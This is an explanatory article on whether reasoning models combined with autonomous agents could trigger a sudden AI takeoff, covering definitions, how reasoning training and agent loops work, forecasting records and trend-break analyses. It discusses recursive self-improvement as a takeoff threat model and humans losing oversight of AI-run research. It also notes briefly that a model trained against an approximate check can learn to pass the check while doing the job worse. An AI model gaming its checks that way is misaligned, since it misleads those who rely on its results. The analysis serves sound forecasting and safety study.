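# Could reasoning models combined with autonomous agents cause a sudden AI takeoff?

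## What counts as a takeoff, and what reasoning models and agents add

In AI forecasting, a takeoff is a period in which AI capability grows far faster than before, whether or not it starts with a jump. One takeoff scenario depends on two kinds of system that spread in 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Agents are models that act on a computer by writing and running programs, reading the results and carrying on towards a goal. The claim is that the two together can do AI research. Better AI would then do better AI research, each round of improvement would come sooner than the last, and steady progress would become sudden. Some forecasters add that most people would notice late, because such growth looks unremarkable until shortly before it becomes overwhelming.

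The extreme case has an older name, the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea is no longer fringe, though they call the evidence for it preliminary.

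The answer matters mainly because of how much AI could change in a short time. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, a company three months ahead of its rival would hold a lead worth two and a half years of progress at today's speed, and a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth. Chan and colleagues also worry about oversight, since people who do less of the research lose both the chance and the skill to spot problems in it. But rules written for an explosion that never comes could also do harm, by delaying useful technology and giving governments powers that they might abuse.

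### Growth, jumps and takeoffs

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the time it takes to double stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The table shows three quantities that all start at 100. In the last column, the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5.

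| Months elapsed | Adds 50 a year | Doubles every 12 months | Doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| 18 | 175 | 283 | 400 |
| 21 | 188 | 336 | 800 |
| 22.5 | 194 | 367 | 1,600 |

The last two columns have the same value at month 12, so an observer with only those two readings could not tell which process produced them. Less than a year later, one value is more than four times the other. The shrinking doubling times add up to 24 months, so the third formula has no finite value at month 24.

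The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this pattern in 1985 as a toy model of machines that improve machines. Ord (2026) retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Each round of improvement takes time to design, train and test, and that time is very unlikely to shrink to zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time before some limit slowed it, producing an S-curve.

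Evidence that AI progress is nonlinear is often used to argue that it will be sudden, but a steady exponential is nonlinear and contains no jump. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year computing power per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute (computation adjusted for how well the software uses it). Ten years at that rate give a factor of ten billion. The tenth year alone adds nine times everything accumulated up to its start, which would feel explosive to anyone living through it, even though the growth rate is the same as in the first year.

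It is also unclear how much a tenfold rise in effective compute adds to capability. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, capability grows only linearly while compute grows exponentially. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between. So anyone describing the shape of AI progress has to specify what they are measuring, such as compute or capability.

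A discontinuity is a single step that puts progress years ahead of its previous trend. The AI researcher Katja Grace proposed measuring it by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terms, quotes her wording. A jump from 200 to 400 equals four years of progress for the quantity in the table that adds 50 a year, but only one year for the quantity that doubles yearly. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on the trend fitted to the earlier points, and Grace concedes that choosing this trend takes judgement. Even long trends can mislead, since someone who extrapolated the technological progress of the eighteenth century would not have predicted that of the nineteenth.

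Takeoff is the least precisely defined of these terms. AI Impacts, a research group, defines it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and writers have measured its speed in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time between roughly human-level AI and AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. On this measure, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff by economic growth, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate in the modern record of the world economy. Tom Davidson, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, measured the time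 between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

Two people can thus agree on everything that will happen and still disagree on whether to call it fast. Chan and colleagues would call years of progress squeezed into months an intelligence explosion, but it would probably count as only moderate on Bostrom's scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar, reserving "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging evidence, because it describes something that could actually happen.

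### How a reasoning model works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. To make a reasoning model, developers add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the fullest public accounts of this process.

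They began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems with known answers. They told it to write out its working before its final answer, but prescribed nothing about the working itself. An automatic checker then compared the final answer with the correct one. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. Training made the kind of output that earned rewards more likely, and the cycle repeated. They didn't show the model any worked examples during this stage.

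During training, the model's average score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, without any instruction to do so. It began to check its steps, abandon approaches that failed and try others, because outputs that included this checking and revising led to correct answers more often.

When answering, a reasoning model can use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one by writing more working. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that performance rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Developers had until then relied mostly on bigger models and more text, so this gave them two more ways to improve capability. However, each equal gain in accuracy tends to require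 multiplying the computation, so longer working is better for getting results earlier than for producing them without limit.

This training method depends on a reliable way to check answers, which Guo and colleagues list as a requirement alongside hard questions and enough computing power. In their results, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems greatly improved performance in mathematics and code but did little for benchmarks of which answers users prefer. Those scores improved when the team added other data and other rewards. Tasks whose results a machine can check quickly are called verifiable tasks. Programming is an example, because a computer can test a program in seconds, whereas it can't test a ten-year business strategy or a climate forecast that way. How far skill on verifiable tasks carries over to other tasks is one of the main disagreements in the takeoff debate.

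On the optimistic view, a check need not be exact. *Glimpses of AI Progress*, an early-2025 Pathways AI essay for people who work on AI policy, points to approximate checks for legal writing and website navigation, built from specialised models and rules of thumb. The essay also acknowledges that a model trained hard against an approximate check can get better at passing the check while getting worse at the job.

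### How an agent works

DeepSeek's finished model could not use a search engine or a calculator. An agent can use such tools because developers connect its model to software that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. The agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing and revising.

Suppose an agent's goal is to speed up a program that trains AI models. The agent reads the code and plans a change, perhaps removing a step that copies data needlessly. It edits the file and runs the program. If the program crashes, the error message goes into the model's next input, and the agent tries a repair. If the program runs but takes just as long, that is evidence against the agent's original guess, and it tries a different change. The loop ends when the agent reaches the target, gives up or runs out of budget.

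Reasoning makes this loop far more useful because it reduces mistakes, which compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. Real tasks are more forgiving, but mostly for agents that notice their mistakes, and reinforcement learning encourages the checking and backtracking that help them do so. The loop also helps reasoning. Reasoning alone can't settle whether a change to a program makes it faster, but an agent can run the program and find out.

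AI research suits the combination of reasoning models and agents unusually well because much of it happens entirely on computers and many of its results are numbers, such as a model's error rate or the time a training run takes. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where an advance may have to wait for slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. But feedback in AI research can also be slow or unreliable. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a full training run can take three months or more.

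### From Good's machine to the automated researcher

The argument behind a sudden AI takeoff dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

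Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine's ability to design its successor guarantees only that it can produce a successor. If good ideas become harder to find, each round may yield less than the one before. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for example, never add up to more than 20. The process can also stall for lack of something that intelligence does not provide, such as computing power for experiments.

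For decades the argument was also not about any particular machine. That began to change in July 2024, when OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of AI progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), drawing on a Bloomberg report, listed the levels as chatbots, reasoners with human-level problem-solving, agents that take actions, innovators that aid in invention, and organizations, or AI that can do an organization's work. OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. PYMNTS, drawing on the same report, said that level-three agents would be able to spend several days acting for a user. Axios fairly complained that "reasoning" might prove as hard to define as the "general intelligence" it was meant to clarify. The scale set out what OpenAI hoped to build and in what order, but it gave no basis for predicting whether, or how soon, one level would bring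 about the next.

Essays in early 2025 added AI research as the step connecting reasoning models and agents to a takeoff. By then o1 existed and DeepSeek had published its training method. The Pathways AI essay argues that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks produces models that reason, that reasoning makes agents reliable over longer tasks, and that agents that can do AI research might speed up the search for better models. It predicted that leading companies would have prototypes of a fully automated researcher by the end of 2025. In April 2025, *AI 2027* presented the same chain of events as a scenario with dates.

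This version needs only a machine that is good at the tasks that make up AI research, many of which are programming, whereas Good's needs one that beats people at everything. That makes it easier to believe and test, but it would also run into bottlenecks sooner. The Pathways AI essay observes that research teams already have more ideas than they have computing power to test. Agents that write code instantly would shorten the engineering but not the wait for computers. The result might be only a one-time increase in the speed of research, or it might be a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The essay calls the speed of that loop the biggest unanswered question.

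### Three questions

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates three claims that discussions of takeoff often merge: that AI assists research, that improvements in AI strengthen this assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to keep itself going. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. When measuring progress, it similarly helps to ask separately whether progress has sped up, whether AI is the cause, and whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

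Progress has sped up if its trend is faster than before, whatever the cause. For example, a quantity that used to double every twelve months and now doubles every six has sped up. If it instead jumped once and then went back to doubling every twelve months, that is a discontinuity rather than a speedup, and it has different implications for the following year.

Finding the cause of a speed-up is harder. Human researchers devised the training behind reasoning models, so if that training made capability rise faster, the speed-up was real but did not come from AI doing AI research. Rising spending can also make capability rise faster. Even heavy use of AI inside a company doesn't establish that AI sped up progress. For example, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision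 in March 2026 and 26% in August. That increase doesn't show how much sooner the next model arrived, because time saved on one task may only be spent waiting for another to finish.

An acceleration caused by AI could still end. If agents doubled the speed of research once and then stopped improving it, progress would continue at twice the old pace, with no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only when AI can keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, for the same reasons that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate from September 2026 is that the feedback loops are still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

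## Why exponential progress is hard to see: the record of AI forecasts

The prediction that most people would notice a takeoff late depends on the claim that people expect something to change by about as much as it did recently. For a quantity that doubles every year, this gives a forecast that is somewhat too low for next year and far too low for five years from now, so steady growth seems flat for a long time and then abrupt. Psychologists have demonstrated this error many times. It is less clear that it explains the record of AI forecasts, because many of them came from people who understand exponential growth well.

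### How people misjudge growth

In the classic experiments, from 1975, the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria had people continue exponential series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971, then at 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Someone who instead adds the latest yearly increase, 93, for each of the five years gets 613.

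The 1975 results suggest that a typical person would do even worse. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise them with a simple model in which people assume steady exponential growth, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. For the index above, someone using a fifth of the true exponent would multiply by about 1.2 a year instead of 2.7 and predict roughly 400 for 1980, under 2% of the right answer. So people do allow for compounding, though far too little, and it is not quite accurate to say that they extend the past in a straight line.

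Seeing more of the series did not reduce people's errors, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates. People made smaller errors when Timmers and Wagenaar presented growth as a decline, using an index that fell from 22,026 to 8,103, then 2,981, and eventually 3.

People make a similar error when they read graphs. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. Mathematical knowledge helped, and so did a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. AI forecasters tend to know mathematics and often use logarithmic scales, so there is reason to expect their bias to be smaller.

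The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test how people judge exponential growth when it matters to them. In late March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of five recent days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating growth over the period by 45.7% on average. They had misjudged the growth rate rather than simply thinking the epidemic was small, since their early estimates were too high.

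Two further experiments tried to correct the error. In one, the researchers told a randomly chosen group that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget that the spread speeds up each day. This group's estimates curved upwards more than the control group's, though still less than the real figures. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead, when five doublings would have multiplied it by 32. One group first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered straight away. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from working through the steps. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing. Earlier researchers had found the bias much harder to correct, and Lammers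 and colleagues suspect that the personal threat made people readier to learn.

People may undervalue early action even by the standard of their own forecasts. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) had participants forecast the number of cases under fast and slow growth, and estimate how many cases slower growth would avoid. That estimate should equal the difference between the two forecasts. Among participants who were asked about avoided cases first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times estimated less than that difference.

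### Scoring the AI forecasts

Forecasters must first decide which AI trend to extend, because AI capability has no case count or known doubling time like those available early in an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute has one of the larger records of how accurate their forecasts are. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then.

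The participants badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached on three benchmarks a 9.3% chance in mathematics, 7.2% in general knowledge and 20.1% in reading comprehension. Specialists had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%.

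But the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. A general blindness to exponential growth would probably have made these forecasts too low as well, so the participants seem to have misjudged which technologies would improve quickly. Across all the questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

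The institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and their forecasts have continued to miss. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed.

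In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who sat on this panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more bullish than most of the panel's. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

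Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

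Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The biggest surprises came from mathematics and programming, where many tasks have results that can be checked. Revenue is the main exception, and it matters because it depends on what customers will pay for, not on benchmark scores.

Todd gives two reasons for being slow. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun the year before would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without that training. Splitting the difference was a sensible response to uncertainty and didn't involve misperceiving exponentials. The second reason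 is closer to the error found in laboratory studies. Todd had treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, and had not fully appreciated that it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast went wrong faster than Todd's. Cotra works at METR, which measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, in human working time. In January 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. This time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her estimate to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6. In March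 Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The measurement behind this change of mind was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was barely above the previous model's score. METR had few tasks that long, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, relying more on the results for individual tasks. Of 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also produced a C compiler and a web browser, each of which would take people weeks or months. These results were good grounds for thinking 24 hours was too low, but they gave much weaker support for any particular replacement.

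Even so, the panel's forecasts that spring were well below Cotra's. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions of the time horizon at the stricter standard of 80% success. That horizon was then 1.5 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

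The panel's longer forecast looks even more like the bias in the experiments. The median expert thought AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would happen by around the middle of 2027 if this measure doubled as often as the 50% one had since 2019. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, as superforecasters may have when they answered 2028, but someone who allowed for too little compounding would give much the same answer.

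### A group that was mostly right

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the start of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Figures in brackets include the results of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which came out while the survey was running.

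| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
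| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, whereas Todd, answering more than half a year later, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Since the benchmark was the same, the difference must come from the forecasters and the trends they chose.

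They overestimated progress only on SWE-bench. Some argued that scores had entered the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the maximum, but scores reached only 81%, and Epoch AI found no clear reason why. So people who have learned to expect rapid growth can overestimate it. Cotra, who came third out of the 421, instead underestimated progress in her next forecast of software skills, which proved too slow within two months.

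Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This rule of thumb covers only claims that have already come due. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on its panel, notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Leaders who were nearly right about the next year of products could still be wrong about imminent superintelligence. The *AI 2027* scenario also ran ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

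### Why slow forecasts do not imply a takeoff

A forecaster can be wrong by more every year even when the trend is steady. Suppose a capability doubles every six months and a forecaster believes it doubles every twelve. The forecast will be too low by a factor of two after one year, four after two years and eight after three. People may mistake the growing error for acceleration, but it grows only because the original mistake about the doubling time compounds.

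The evidence of acceleration would be stronger if people who had correctly extended the latest trend had repeatedly predicted too little progress. Cotra's forecast comes closest to this, because she started from the measured doubling time and allowed for a possible speed-up. Todd also admits he gave too little weight to further acceleration. But these are only two forecasters over a short period, and one of the key measurements had an uncertainty interval more than 60 hours wide.

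An S-curve adds another difficulty, because it looks exponential at first. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the processes people call exponential run into limits, so a curve that levels off may fit better in the long run. Benchmark scores must level off, since no model can score more than 100%. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) double at regular intervals. Its scores would be 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%. The score rises slowly at first, then by as much as 17 points in one interval, then slowly again, even though the odds double every time.

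FrontierMath roughly fits this pattern. The odds doubled five times as scores rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, then about four and a half times as scores rose to 94% in the roughly nine months to September 2026. The pace increased somewhat, but far less than the 53-point gain suggests. This is only one way to convert scores into progress, and it can't measure how far mathematical ability might go once a benchmark has run out of questions. But it shows how Todd's forecast could fail so badly without any jump in the underlying trend.

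The bias in the experiments would matter most if growth became faster than exponential, because even people who had learned to extend an exponential correctly would then underestimate it. But a good record on recent benchmarks doesn't show whose view of that possibility to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The next batch of those questions resolves in 2030, and many of the people now forecasting a takeoff expect it to happen by then.

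## The arrival of reasoning models: did the trend break?

If a new kind of AI can suddenly put the field years ahead of schedule, reasoning models were a good candidate. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and OpenAI's o3 in April. Enough time has now passed to check whether they changed the trend.

When reasoning models arrived, capability could have jumped once and then kept improving at the old pace. It could instead have started improving at a faster, steady pace, or by a larger amount each year. Only the last of these would look like the early part of an intelligence explosion.

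### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports how often AI Impacts found sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years early the record had arrived. Ten events put some measure more than a century ahead of the trend, and another five put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. All fifteen were clearly outside any plausible extrapolation. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but those trends were too noisy, short or irregular for the gap to mean much.

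Clear century-sized jumps appeared in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained a jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. In an average trend, such a jump occurred about once every thousand years.

Many of the big jumps involved a threshold. In 1919 two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which AI Impacts (2015) scored as 351 years of progress at the past rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they couldn't set this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they could, the record rose at once to reflect all those years of gains in speed. AI could jump in the same way if agents improved gradually but were useless for running whole research projects until their error rate fell below some level.

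How far a jump departs from the earlier trend can depend heavily on which trend is chosen. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which Grace used as the earlier trend, had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterward.

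Other jumps were followed by further progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, about three times the previous record temperature, and soon found related materials that do so at about 125 kelvin. Grace calls the link between discontinuities and changes in growth rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

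The study found no substantial discontinuity in the two AI trends it included, chess and image recognition. Even AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### A scale for capability

How many years ahead of trend an AI model is can depend heavily on the scale used to draw the trend. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 1% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and Llama 3.1 (July 2024), the best model before o1, scored 10%. Then o1-mini scored 47%. A straight line through the first two scores would have reached 47% more than five years after o1-mini did. If the odds of a right answer had instead kept multiplying at the earlier rate, scores would have reached 47% only about a year after o1-mini. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows that the same jump can be worth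 five times as many years of progress on one scale as on another.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at a common scale that does not depend on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it works. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises. The predicted score is

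score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The predicted scores follow an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker model scores close to zero, and a much stronger one scores close to 100%. A computer adjusts the capability and difficulty numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

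The method can compare models that have no useful test in common, as long as other models link them through overlapping tests. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on the mock AIME, so the AIME must be much harder. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder than the AIME. A chain of such overlaps puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale, even though GSM8K is too easy for GPT-5 and FrontierMath is too hard for GPT-4.

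The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. GPT-5's capability is 2.65 in the paper and 150 on the public index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is at 130. Calling GPT-5 15% more capable on that basis would be meaningless. The spacing between models is also partly a choice, because a different S-curve would change it. With the paper's curve and a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 73% to 88%.

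The same models can appear on a straight line in a chart of capability and on an exponential in a chart of time horizon, because time horizon grows exponentially with capability. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon, in minutes, was roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability. The best model's capability had been rising by a steady 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year under this formula. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to about four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours. Another increase of the same size would bring the time horizon to about 145 hours. The two charts contain nearly the same information in different units, so neither shows the shape of AI progress more truly than the other.

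A sudden break in the trend is easier to test for than exponential growth, because a smooth change of units can make a straight trend curved or a curved one straight, but it can't create or remove a sudden change in slope on a particular date.

### The size of the step

Epoch AI's data from September 2026 show a step up at the arrival of o1. A trend line through the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. A line through the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14 points a year. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the first line was at 132.6 and the second at 137.3. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

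Nine months of progress in a day is a lot for a technology that people plan around, but it is less than a tenth of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted. The estimate is also rough, because the 90% ranges for a new model on that day overlap, at about 127 to 138 on the older line and 133 to 141 on the reasoning line. One check on the estimate is GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training and passed o1-mini's score five and a half months later.

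DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. The 6.6-point gap equals about a year of progress at the older pace. Epoch AI estimates that the further training used only about 15% of the total computation. This is strong evidence that reasoning training itself produced a jump in scores, at least on the kinds of tests in the index.

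The gap between the trend lines grew to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025, which is over 15 months of progress at the older pace. If the older trend had continued, the steeper slope would have added more to the gap than the initial jump by about April.

### One line, two lines or a curve

Drawing separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models assumes that this is the right way to divide the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that assumption on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

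The analysis compared how well eight formulas fit each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which could differ in height and slope. A third allowed one bend in the line if the data justified it. The other five could keep getting steeper, and ranged from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still be useless for prediction. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only and checked how well it predicted the following six months. Epoch AI then added the next model and repeated the test until it ran out of data.

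On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up rather than following a single line. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any one measure, however, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data available in April 2026 were also consistent with progress still accelerating. Epoch AI also checked whether the best-predicting fit changed when it left out a model or a block of data, which it describes as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

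The comparison unfairly favored the separate lines because they relied on Epoch AI's label "reasoning model", which no forecaster could have used before September 2024. Their better performance shows that the label describes the past well, but doesn't mean anyone could have predicted the break.

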